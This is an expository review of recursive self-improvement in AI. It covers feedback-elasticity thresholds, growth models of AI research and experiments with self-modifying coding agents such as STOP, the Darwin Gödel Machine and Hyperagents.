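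Suppose instead that he owns $100,000 in bonds that pay 5 percent, and reinvests 80 percent of the coupons. In the first year he receives $5,000 and buys $4,000 of new bonds, so the next year's coupons come to $5,200. His holding grows by 4 percent a year, doubles in about 18 years and reaches about $711,000 after 50. If he spent all the coupons, he would still have $100,000.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, posted a few days earlier, Yudkowsky described the general change as one from y = f(t), where a process depends on time, to dy/dt = f(y), where its rate of change depends on what it has already produced. He didn't think solving such an equation would describe a real self-improving AI, but he used it to explain why he did not expect past trends to continue.

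### Pushing the level up from outside

Investing every year creates this feedback only if the amount invested rises with income. The man could instead buy a $100 bond each year out of habit, whatever he earned. Yudkowsky's test is to imagine that the man unexpectedly receives $10,000. If he goes on buying $100 of bonds a year, the windfall makes no lasting difference to his income. If he usually invests half of any money he receives, he puts $5,000 into bonds, and at 5 percent his annual income rises by $250. In general, the test is to raise the level from outside and see whether the rate of improvement rises too.

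A compiler that compiles itself fails this test. Suppose the team in the worked example gets a hand-tuned version of copy 2 that runs twice as fast. It still computes the same function, so when it compiles the source it produces the ordinary copy 2, and the extra speed is lost after one round.

Yudkowsky also applied the test to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Tim Tyler had argued that this process was already recursive, because chip engineers use computers. In 2008, Yudkowsky asked what would happen if Intel's engineers had only 1998 computers, or had 2018 computers in sealed boxes, so they could use the speed but not study the design. He guessed that the next doubling would take about 19 months with the 1998 computers and 17 with the 2018 computers, instead of 18.

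Yudkowsky's guess implies a feedback elasticity of roughly 0.01. Ten years of Moore's law multiplies computing power by about 100, and he guesses that this changes the engineers' pace by about 6 percent. At that elasticity, 1 percent more computing power would speed up the engineers by about a hundredth of a percent.

The guess may be too low. One commenter argued that nobody could design a modern chip on 1998 hardware, because engineers have to simulate the chip before they make it. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old machines together and still spend only a small part of its income on them. Neither he nor the commenter worked at Intel, and he conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be harder.

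Yudkowsky then changed the case so that the engineers were uploads, human minds running as software on the chips that their own factories make. With chips from six doublings in the future, they would think and work 64 times as fast, and progress would speed up by the same factor. The elasticity of this loop is 1. Without those future chips, the uploads would need 18 months for the first doubling, 9 for the second and 4.5 for the third, so computing power would become infinite after 36 months. Yudkowsky pointed out that physics does not allow this, and that the scenario was unrealistic anyway. He only wanted to show how different engineers who run on computers are from engineers who use them.

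### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson asked what "recursive" meant. If it means accelerating growth, whether a given scenario is recursive is an open question. It could also mean a loop of factors that each help the next one grow, but Hanson said some such loops do not accelerate, so whether a given loop does is also an open question. He also complained that the model of the uploads left out things that even the simplest standard growth models include.

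Yudkowsky agreed that a loop need not lead to a sudden rise. He expected most AIs not to take off, and said that a system with flat returns could stay stuck for a billion years, which is why self-optimizing compilers don't explode. With weak enough returns, a system that depends on its own output grows more slowly than one that depends only on time. He saw recursion as the difference between a system in which much more computing power would speed up Intel's progress "tremendously" and one in which it would have only small effects.

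Hanson replied that he did not know where the line between these lay. He thought Yudkowsky might be able to define it in a very simple model, but he did not see how to extend it to realistic ones.

### The threshold in a simple model

In a very simple model, the line is easy to find. Let A be a system's level, such as its speed or skill, and suppose that

dA/dt = A<sup>E</sup>

The left side is the rate at which the level rises, and E is the feedback elasticity. If the level is 1 percent higher, the rate is about E percent higher. To run the push test, we can compare a system that starts at 1 with one pushed up to 2.

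| E | Time | Level, starting at 1 | Level, starting at 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 36 | 41.1 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 10 | 22,026 | 44,053 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 4 | 23.3 | 5.8 |

When E is 0.5, the equation makes the square root of A rise by one half per unit of time. After ten units, it has risen from 1 to 6 in one system and from 1.41 to 6.41 in the other, so A has reached 36 and 41.1. When E is 1.5, one divided by the square root of A falls by one half per unit of time. After one unit, it has fallen from 1 to 0.5 in the first system and from 0.707 to 0.207 in the second, so A has reached 4 and 23.3.

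The threshold is at E = 1 because the growth rate, the rate of increase divided by the level, is A<sup>E</sup> / A = A<sup>E − 1</sup>. The system that started at 2 is always at the higher level. If E is below 1, the higher system has a lower growth rate, so the ratio between the two levels shrinks toward 1. If E is 1, both systems grow at the same rate and the ratio stays at 2. If E is above 1, the higher system has a higher growth rate and the ratio increases.

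The same threshold appears in doubling times. Each doubling takes 2<sup>1 − E</sup> times as long as the one before, which is 1.41 times as long for E = 0.5 and 0.71 times as long for E = 1.5.

Hanson was therefore right about loops that don't accelerate. At E = 0.5, every gain speeds up later gains, and the gap between the two systems widens from 1 to 5.1. But the percentage growth rate still falls, from 100 percent per unit of time at level 1 to 17 percent at level 36. The push is a one-time gain in the strictest sense only at E = 0, where the gap stays at exactly 1.

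Compilers that search under a time limit have the same threshold, but below it they level off because each round starts again from the unoptimized source. In this model every gain adds to the last, so growth never stops, even at E = 0. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, points out that this endless growth is a side effect of using a power of A. Equations in which returns fall to zero at some level do have a ceiling.

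Yudkowsky argued that a system which feeds back into itself should "either flatline or blow up", since steady growth would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns. The equation partly supports him, because growth is exponential only if E is exactly 1. But a system with E near 1 can seem to grow steadily for a very long time. At E = 1.1, the growth rate doubles only after the level rises a thousandfold, and at E = 0.9 the same rise halves it.

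### Level effects and growth effects

Economists similarly distinguish level effects from growth effects. A level effect multiplies a country's income by some factor but leaves its long-run growth rate unchanged, while a growth effect changes that rate. If income grows by 2 percent a year, a reform that makes everyone 10 percent richer once is a level effect, and a reform that raises growth to 2.1 percent is a growth effect. A country that adopts the second reform would need about 97 years to overtake an otherwise identical country that adopts the first.

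To see which effect an improvement has, we need a model with researchers in it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = L<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>1 − β</sup>

Here A is the level of technology and L is the number of researchers. λ is at most 1, and is lower if researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The elasticity E is 1 − β, so it is below 1 as long as ideas get harder to find.

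Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.5, and a country permanently doubles its number of researchers. Technology at first advances twice as fast. As the level of technology rises, new ideas become harder to find, and the growth rate gradually returns to its original path. Technology ends up four times as high as it would have been without the extra researchers, which is a level effect. If β were 0.1, the final factor would be 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, though it would take much longer to reach.

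| E | Doubling the level once | Doubling the researchers for good |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Advantage fades in proportion | Level effect |
| 1 | Level effect | Growth effect |
| Above 1 | Growing advantage | Growing advantage |

According to Cunningham and colleagues, E is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, so steady progress has required more and more research. Chips may therefore have kept up with Moore's law because companies kept expanding their research, with the engineers' own computers contributing little.

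### Adding up several loops

Cunningham and colleagues let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard falls. In AI research, A affects its own progress through two loops. In the first, which is also in Jones's model, past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder. In the second, better algorithms produce more capable AI models, which help find better algorithms.

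The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose 1 percent more efficiency makes models 0.8 percent more capable, and 1 percent more capability speeds up research by 0.5 percent. Then 1 percent more efficiency speeds up research by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 percent through this loop. If past discoveries contribute another 0.4, the total elasticity is 0.8. This total replaces E, so growth accelerates only if the total is above 1.

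With these invented numbers, growth slows even though both loops are positive. If models became useful enough that 1 percent more capability sped up research by 0.9 percent, the loop through the AI would rise to 0.72 and the total to 1.12. Growth would then accelerate even without more people or chips.

This is the extension Hanson asked for. The effect of one factor's influence on another depends on the sum over all loops, so no fixed strength makes that influence "tremendous". An elasticity of 0.01 is negligible if the other loops add up to 0.5, but decisive if they add up to 0.995.

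Good's intelligence explosion therefore would not follow automatically. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even full automation of research would not cause one if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough or something else limits the loop.

In some loops, more capable AI also earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. When several stocks build up at once, simple addition no longer works, and the test is whether the largest eigenvalue of a matrix of elasticities exceeds 1. This eigenvalue measures how much the mutual effects amplify one another. The gains need not reach the whole economy. AI could improve rapidly at optimizing algorithms but slowly at other work, because the loop needs only the abilities that help with AI research.

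### Growth spurts and bottlenecks

Elasticities can change as a system improves, so acceleration can be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help much more with some parts of building a model than with others, and they describe two ways this could lead to a spurt.

Gains can stop compounding when the part that AI improves nears a natural limit. If the kernels that train a model use 50 percent of a chip's capacity, better kernels can run at most twice as fast, no matter how good the AI that writes them is.

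In the other, a part that AI does not improve becomes the bottleneck. Suppose a training run consists of two steps that take 50 hours each, and AI keeps halving the time of the second:

| Second step | Whole run | Second step's share |
|---|---|---|
| 50 hours | 100 hours | 50% |
| 25 hours | 75 hours | 33% |
| 12.5 hours | 62.5 hours | 20% |
| 6.25 hours | 56.25 hours | 11% |

The share in the last column is also an elasticity. When the second step takes half of the time, speeding it up by 1 percent speeds up the run by 0.5 percent. This share is a factor in the strength of every loop that passes through the step. If a loop's other factors multiply to 2.4 and no other loop affects the step, the loop's strength is 1.2 at the start and 0.8 after the step's time has halved. Progress on the second step accelerates at first and then slows, and the whole run never takes less than 50 hours.

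In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) develops the idea of bottlenecks further. Standard models treat units of research as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and divides AI progress into capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all) and efficiency (how much work a given amount of computing power does on those tasks).

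With fixed numbers of people and chips, neither greater efficiency nor greater capability is enough alone for gains to compound. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do limit the overall speed-up. When no task can substitute for another, the limit is 1/(1 − s), as in the example of tools that improve tools, except that s is now the share of the work that AI does. If only capability improves, AI can do more tasks, but the same chips are spread across all of them, so the total amount of AI labour does not increase.

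In Tadepalli's model, growth accelerates if, and only if, each doubling of the research done so far more than doubles both the AI labour that the chips supply and the limit that the remaining human tasks place on research. A surplus in one cannot make up for a shortfall in the other. Adding up loops is still correct for small changes from a system's current state, but a sum above 1 today is a poor guide to growth after the scarcer input has become the bottleneck.

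### Why fast progress is not evidence of compounding

The threshold depends on how strongly improvements feed back, and a system can improve quickly for other reasons. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, makes this precise with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for the average number of people each patient infects:

R = χa/σ

A small step in AI capability would, if nothing got in the way, make later research more productive by some percentage, a. Only a fraction of this gain, χ, survives testing, training and deployment to benefit the next system. The step also uses up some of the easier discoveries, which makes further progress harder by a percentage σ. If the surviving gain, χa, is larger than σ, then R is above 1 and the step's effect grows from one development cycle to the next; if it is smaller, R is below 1 and the effect fades.

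Suppose a step would make research 8 percent more productive, half of that gain survives, and progress becomes 5 percent harder. R is then 4/5, or 0.8. If the laboratory improved its testing so that three quarters of the gain survived, R would be 6/5, or 1.2, with no change in the AI.

If the laboratory instead doubles its staff and its chips, then in Burtsev's basic model it advances twice as fast but also uses up easy discoveries twice as fast, so R stays at 0.8. Its progress would look impressive, but each gain would still fade. A laboratory that had just reached an R of 1.01 might show nothing unusual, because amplification is very slow near the threshold. Burtsev concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification. Detecting it requires measuring the feedback and the growing difficulty over several cycles, which is another form of the push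 test.

If we ignore delays, R is above 1 exactly when E is above 1. Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, so steps of the same size multiply the level by the same factor. Growth then accelerates when a step adds more to research productivity than it takes away, which means χa is larger than σ.

Delays limit how fast gains can compound, but they do not change the threshold. If R is 1.2 and an improvement takes six months to benefit research, the effect of a push takes about 1.9 years to double, however many people and chips the laboratory adds. To go faster, the laboratory would have to shorten the cycle or raise R.

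Burtsev also considers groups of laboratories that learn from one another. Suppose there are three, and each has an R of 0.6 on its own but gains 0.25 from each of the other two. The group then has an R of 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.1, so gains compound across the group although they would fade in any one laboratory alone. This supports Hanson's view that the feedback does not have to take place inside a single mind.

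### The time each round takes

In the simple model with E = 1.5, the system that starts at 1 reaches an infinite level at time 2. No real system will do this. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August by the research group Forethought, Ord (2026) shows that the result also depends on the equation's hidden assumption that every gain starts to feed back immediately.

Real feedback comes in rounds. A new model has to finish training before it can help build the next one, and this can take months. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If no round can be shorter than some fixed minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so the level on that date is finite, however strong the feedback is.

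Growth can still be extremely fast. If each round adds the square of the current level, a system that starts at 1 goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. With six-month rounds, that takes two and a half years. The corresponding continuous equation, dA/dt = A<sup>2</sup>, reaches infinity in the time of one round.

The level can grow without bound in finite time only if the rounds shrink quickly enough that infinitely many of them take a finite total time. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do not shrink quickly enough, because their sum has no limit. Ord shows that the level would then stay finite on every date even if each round multiplied it by 2<sup>A</sup>. If the nth round takes 1/n<sup>1.01</sup> years, which is only slightly less, the total time is finite, and the level grows without bound even if the rounds add only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on to it.

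Yudkowsky's uploads meet this condition, since each round takes half as long as the one before. Ray Solomonoff had described the same series in 1985, in which the first doubling takes two years and the level becomes infinite after four. But Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone can make rounds arbitrarily short. An AI can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but that software is only a small part of what makes AI better at research, and the gains from redesigning it would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same.

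Ord thinks progress is more likely to go through several phases. It is exponential at first, at a pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter and growth accelerates. Once rounds cannot get any shorter, growth may settle into a much faster exponential. It finally levels off as the AI approaches some limit.

Ord also concludes that no measurement over a limited period can show whether the level will become infinite by a finite date, because that depends on the whole future course of the feedback. In one of Ord's examples, dA/dt = A log A, the elasticity is always above 1 but falls towards 1 as the level rises. Growth accelerates forever, yet the level is finite on every date. Ord notes that the inventor Ray Kurzweil, although famous for predicting a "singularity", had earlier argued that this kind of growth was more plausible than an infinite level.

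### If returns are logarithmic

Feedback can also be far below the threshold. In a 2018 post for Princeton CITP, the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Edward Felten supposed that a machine's rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence:

dA/dt = log A

Intelligence then grows roughly like T log T, where T is time, which is barely faster than a straight line. The elasticity E is one divided by the natural logarithm of A, so it falls from 0.43 at a level of 10 to 0.14 at 1,000 and 0.07 at a million. The machine always improves itself, and does so faster as it gets smarter, but each gain matters less than the one before.

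Felten's evidence came from chess. For more than 30 years, computers and chess algorithms had improved exponentially, yet the programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, had risen in almost a straight line. Felten found it very plausible that designing machines has similarly diminishing returns, but said nobody could know for sure. He thought people who believe in an intelligence explosion had to explain why machine design would be different.

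The chess example is weaker than it looks because Elo ratings are logarithmic. A player with a 100-point lead should score about 64 percent, or odds of 1.78 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.78. Ord points out that we could equally describe steady gains in Elo as exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. It is unclear which scale is natural, and the choice affects E. A level that grows exponentially has an E of 1, but its logarithm grows linearly and has an E of 0. Ord's condition for unbounded growth in finite time is more robust, because if a level grows without bound, so does its logarithm.

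Cunningham and colleagues avoid part of this problem, because a loop's strength does not depend on the scale used for capability. Suppose that doubling a program's efficiency adds 50 points to its design skill, and that 50 points of skill make research 41 percent faster. Doubling efficiency then makes research 1.41 times as fast, an elasticity of 0.5 regardless of how the points are defined. Efficiency itself has a natural unit, the computing power needed for a fixed result. Felten's chart covers only the link from computing power to skill. His conclusion also depends on the link from design skill to the rate of progress, which is missing in chess because chess programs do not design their successors.

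### Large one-time gains and slow compounding ones

Whether gains compound is a separate question from how large they are. Felten's example is a savings account that pays 1 percent interest, which compounds forever but takes about 231 years to grow tenfold. Ord considers the opposite case, a one-time speed-up in which AI makes research ten times as fast and changes nothing else about its course. Each year would then bring a decade's worth of progress, which Ord thinks could be dangerously fast even though the speed-up never grows.

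Burtsev simulated several cases that differ only in a, the strength of the feedback. Each starts from the same level and passes two marks on the capability scale, one for broadly competent AI and one for much more capable AI. The assumptions are illustrative, so the years are useful only for comparing cases. The peak values of R follow from the model's formula.

| Strength of feedback (a) | Highest R | Years to lower mark | Years to upper mark |
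|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

When a is 0.5, gains never compound, but the system still reaches the upper mark 22 years earlier than with no feedback. When a is 3, R rises only slightly above 1 and drops below it again well before the lower mark, because progress gets harder as the system approaches the limits of its design. The system still reaches the upper mark 71 years earlier, because it keeps the gains from this short period of compounding and also benefits from the weaker feedback before and after it.

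## Experiments with programs that rewrite their own improver

A system that edits its own code and then scores higher on a test may have become a better improver, or only better at the test. Gains can compound only if the improver gets better, because the improver makes the next round of changes. To find out which has happened, researchers can run the search twice. In one run, each improved version makes the next changes, while in the other, called the frozen-improver control, the original version makes every change. If both runs reach the same score, changing the improver contributed nothing. A self-compiling compiler would give that result, since copies 1 and 2 emit the same code from the same source.

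A weakness of this control is that after a few rounds the two runs contain different programs, so the two improvers are no longer working on the same material. A cleaner test gives an early and a late improver the same starting program and budget, and compares how much each adds. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), a review of the evidence for claims of recursive self-improvement, separates these two designs and finds that in several experiments the budgets matched only partly. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes a stricter test. The improved improver revises itself twice, once with the knowledge it gained from earlier repairs and once without. The revision that used the knowledge must beat both the other revision and the improver it came from.

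### EURISKO

Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, built EURISKO around 1980. The program used heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "investigate extreme cases". Lenat applied it to several fields, including designing computer chips and fleets for Traveller, a space war game. EURISKO stored its heuristics in the same form as the things they worked on, so a heuristic could change another heuristic or itself. For example, it turned "investigate extreme cases" into "investigate cases close to extremes". Most of the conceptual effort went into finding a way to write heuristics so that a small change would usually leave a working rule, since a random change to ordinary code usually breaks it.

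EURISKO became Traveller champion in 1981 without ever having played a human. But Lenat regularly looked through its results and removed the poor heuristics, and he gave himself about 60 percent of the credit for the win. We therefore can't tell from the win how much the program's changes to its own heuristics contributed.

EURISKO's new heuristics eventually led to too few further ones, and Lenat could not restart its progress. He concluded that it lacked everyday knowledge about the world, and in 1984 he started Cyc, a project to enter such knowledge by hand. Yudkowsky thought that EURISKO's changes were either blind or the product of simple rules, and that it lacked "insight", the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most possibilities. He considered Cyc a waste of Lenat's life. A commenter objected that Yudkowsky had not explained what was wrong with Lenat's theory, which the commenter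 found quite plausible.

In both accounts, EURISKO could change any heuristic but lacked the knowledge to choose good changes. Language models have been trained on enormous amounts of human text, including code, so they can supply much of that knowledge.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with an improver program a few lines long. It takes a program and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is itself a program, it can also be run on its own code, in which case each version is scored by how well it improves other programs. The language model, GPT-4, stayed fixed.

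The training task was a puzzle about strings of ten bits, each labeled by whether a hidden selection of its bits contained an odd number of ones. Some labels were wrong, and a program had to work out the labels of new strings. Over five runs, the average score on new puzzles rose during the first three rounds of self-improvement. GPT-4 rewrote the improver to use established search methods, such as keeping several good solutions and developing each further.

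Zelikman and colleagues then compared one of the better improvers, taken after four rounds, with the original on five new tasks. Both started from the same solutions.

| Task | Starting solution | After original improver | After improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring distances between strings | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfying logical formulas | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
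| Dividing a network in two | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| The bit puzzle without wrong labels | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

This is good evidence that the improver got better at improving programs it had not seen before. It is weaker evidence about the loop, because the five tasks do not include improving an improver. Zelikman and colleagues warn that an improver that is better at other tasks is not necessarily better at optimizing itself.

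The same loop lowered scores with weaker models. With GPT-3.5, the average score fell, and only 3 of 25 runs gained at least 3 percent. Sometimes GPT-3.5 proposed a method, such as replacing random pieces of text, that did little harm to a short solution but damaged the improver's longer code. With Mixtral, an open model, scores fell more slowly, partly because its changes were small and mostly harmless. Whether the feedback was positive therefore depended on the language model, which the system could not change.

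In one early version, the scoring code also failed, reporting an accuracy of over 1,000 percent for a program that returned its answers in an unexpected format.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test.

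Their system consists of coding agents, each a Python program that calls a fixed language model and gives it tools for reading and editing files. In each round, the system:

1. picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring;
2. has a reasoning model read the record of a task the parent failed and propose a general improvement;
3. has the parent write that improvement into a copy of its own code;
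4. tests the new agent on coding tasks, and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The archive lets the search return to older agents. Two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents, and a search that kept only the best agent so far would have dropped them.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified tests whether an agent can fix real problems in Python projects, and Polyglot consists of programming exercises in several languages. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The scores below come from subsets of the tasks.

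| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Self-editing, no archive | 23% | 14% |
| Frozen improver, with archive | 39% | 28% |
| Self-editing, with archive | 50% | 38% |

The frozen improver produced 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot. Self-editing added the remaining 11 and 10 points. The run with the frozen improver also levelled off early, as we would expect if self-editing kept the other run improving.

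The improved agents often did well in new settings. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 percent on the full Polyglot benchmark, where the starting agent scored 14.2. When the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the model used in the search, it scored 59.5 percent on SWE-bench, against 19 percent for the starting agent. However, the best agent from the Polyglot run scored only about one point higher than the starting agent when Zhang and colleagues changed its model. All these tests measure how well an agent solves coding tasks, not how well it improves another agent.

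### Why the frozen improver fell behind

Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent that is better at coding will also be better at editing agents, because editing agents is a coding task. Rong He (2026) checked this assumption using their published logs in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*. In the SWE-bench run, better agents did not make better edits, and the average gain per edit fell by about 2 points every ten generations.

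The two improvers differed mainly in how often their edits left a working agent. On SWE-bench, 49 percent of self-edits did, against 33 percent of edits by the frozen improver, and the gap widened over time:

| Edits that left a working agent | First half of run | Second half of run |
|---|---|---|
| Self-editing | 43% | 55% |
| Frozen improver | 42% | 23% |

Most of the gap in the second half arose because the frozen improver did worse as the agents it edited became less like itself. Comparison with the control therefore overstates how much the self-editing agents improved at making changes. The benefit is also limited, because a success rate that starts at 43 percent can rise by a factor of at most 2.3, however long the run lasts.

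The edits look close to random. A typical edit fixed about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. The system chose each edit after studying a particular failed task. In the 145 cases that Rong He could compare, the new agent solved that task 8.3 percent of the time and the other tasks its parent had failed 11.6 percent of the time. This doesn't show that the edits were useless, because a general improvement need not fix the failure that prompted it.

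Such edits could take the score from 20 to 50 percent if they vary widely, because a search that keeps building on the best ones can improve even when the average edit does nothing. Rong He simulated the SWE-bench runs with edits of this kind. The best simulated agents typically reached 51 percent with self-editing, 44 with a frozen improver and 24 without an archive, compared with actual scores of 50, 39 and 23. The simulation used the spread of edits and the share of working agents from the same runs, so it shows only that selection would have been enough to produce these scores, and other explanations remain possible. If selection is the right explanation, the Darwin Gödel Machine resembles a team that makes many randomly varying copies of a compiler and keeps the fastest, except that the machine can also build on each winner.

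### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

If a high score does not make an agent a good improver, a search should not choose parents by score alone. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, first released in October 2025, chooses them by how well their descendants do. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) call an agent and all its descendants a clade, and estimate the agent's promise by the share of tests the whole clade has passed.

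Suppose agent A passes 6 of its 10 tests and its descendants pass 20 of 50, while agent B passes 5 of 10 and its descendants 30 of 50. A has the better score, but its clade, meaning A and its descendants together, has passed 43 percent of its tests, against 58 percent for B's. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually choose B as the next parent.

Wang and colleagues measured how well different estimates predicted the score of an agent's best descendant. On SWE-bench, the correlation (where 1 is a perfect match) was 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's estimate, which relies on the agent's own score, and 0.78 for the clade estimate. On Polyglot, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.63.

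In a search with 800 tests on 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the score from 40 to 56.7 percent in 517 hours of processor time. The Darwin Gödel Machine started from the same agent and reached 53.3 percent in 1,231 hours. The difference in scores is two tasks, which could easily be chance, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine used less than half the processor time. In a longer search with 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks, it raised the score from 53.2 to 61.4 percent. The resulting agent also scored 40.1 percent on unseen tasks from another benchmark, compared with 34.8 percent for its starting agent. The language models were again fixed.

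The rival systems in this comparison also edit themselves, so the scores do not separate the effect of a better improver from that of a better search. A clade can also succeed without a founder that was good at making changes, because descendants inherit most of their code, and an agent that solves many tasks will tend to have offspring that do too. To isolate the founder's ability as an improver, one would have to start all its offspring from the same program and measure how much they gain.

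*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) changes what an agent sees when it edits itself. The agent can compare its own attempts at several tasks, or compare its attempt at one task with another agent's. This raised the Polyglot score from 50.8 to 93.2 percent, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9 percent with the same fixed model and the same number of tests and edits. A run took about 40 hours on eight graphics processors.

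Liu and colleagues then tried the Polyglot agents on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent scored 13.3 percent, below the 16.7 percent its starting agent scored, while Liu and colleagues' agent scored 26.7 percent. They used subsets of the tasks and few independent runs, but the difference on Polyglot is far larger than two tasks. The result is a clear gain in the ability to find improvements, the third grade of change, but the researchers made that gain themselves.

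### Hyperagents

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents rewrite their own code, but a fixed procedure written by people turns each failure into a proposed change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that procedure editable too. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which solves problems, and a meta agent, which changes both the task agent and itself. The language model, the tests and the rule for choosing parent agents stayed fixed in the main experiments.

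An editable improver is not necessarily effective, according to *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of such systems. The revised improver also has to survive and produce later versions. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared hyperagents with a version whose meta agent was frozen. They ran each version five times, for 100 rounds, on two tasks. The tasks were predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and writing a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated robot's behaviour while it learns to move.

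| Median score on test tasks | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Frozen meta agent | 0 | 0.213 |
| Editable meta agent | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The zeros are misleading. The starting agent scored 0 on paper review because it did not give its answers in the required format, and random guesses in that format would have scored well above 0. Part of the 0.710 gain came from fixing the format, which the frozen meta agent usually failed to do in 100 rounds. The robot task is a fairer comparison, and the frozen meta agent achieved about half of the full gain on it.

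The most important experiment tested the improvers on a new task, grading solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Zhang and colleagues froze meta agents that had developed on the first two tasks and gave each 50 rounds to produce a grader. The median gain was 0.63, compared with 0 for the original meta agent. To check which part of the hyperagent was responsible, they transferred the parts separately. The developed meta agent alone gained 0.62, and the developed task agent alone gained only 0.10. Some meta agents had added a record of how each version performed and a memory for lessons from earlier rounds, both of which are useful for almost any task.

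This is the strongest evidence so far that such a system can improve its improver in a general way, although the original meta agent was a very weak baseline. But most of the advantage disappeared in a longer run. Zhang and colleagues gave hyperagents 200 rounds on the grading task and let them edit their meta agents. Those that started with the developed code reached 0.64 and those that started from scratch reached 0.61, but the difference was not statistically significant.

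In the push test, the system that started at a higher level improved much faster early on, but the other system caught up. This happens when feedback is below the threshold for compounding. It could also happen if both systems were close to the best score they could reach, and a grader designed by people scored only 0.67. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

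### Improvers compared from the same start

Several experiments from September 2026 compared improvers more directly. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) describes a system that improves an AI system in rounds, while a second layer rewrites the improver. After the first round, its developers made two copies of the improved system. With the same budget and hidden tests, the original improver raised one copy's average score by 4.9 points, and the rewritten improver raised the other's by 7.2.

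The rewritten improver was therefore about one and a half times as effective, but the gains still shrank from term to term. They fell to 1.5 points or less by the fifth term with rewriting and by the fourth without it, so rewriting delayed the plateau but did not remove it. In systems with low starting scores, the second gain was 43 and 63 percent of the first, and in those with higher scores it was 26 to 39 percent. If each later gain were 63 percent of the one before, all the gains together would be 2.7 times the first. At 26 percent, they would be 1.35 times the first.

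*SelfSearch* (2026) reports a smaller effect. Freezing the improver lowered the final score on SWE-bench Verified by 1.7 points with a GPT model and 2.9 points with a DeepSeek model. Removing the agents' records of earlier attempts lowered the scores by 2.1 and 2.9 points, so in this system the records mattered at least as much as the changes to the improver.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) argues that returns can accelerate only if the agents a search discovers are better at running the search than the agent that discovered them. Its "ignition test" gave the best agent from an earlier search and the original, human-designed agent the same program to improve, with three runs of 50 steps each. The results varied too much to show that either agent was better.

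A fair comparison also has to count the computation that the search uses. *Dalek* (2026) cites a finding that, given the same total computation, automatically evolving the code around a model does not consistently beat using more computation on each task. The evolved code also helped little on new tasks.

### What short runs cannot show

Most of these comparisons involve only two improvers, an early one and a late one. A few early rounds cannot show which side of the threshold a system is on, as with optimizers that search under a time limit. To find out, researchers would need to test a series of improvers on the same starting program and measure how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

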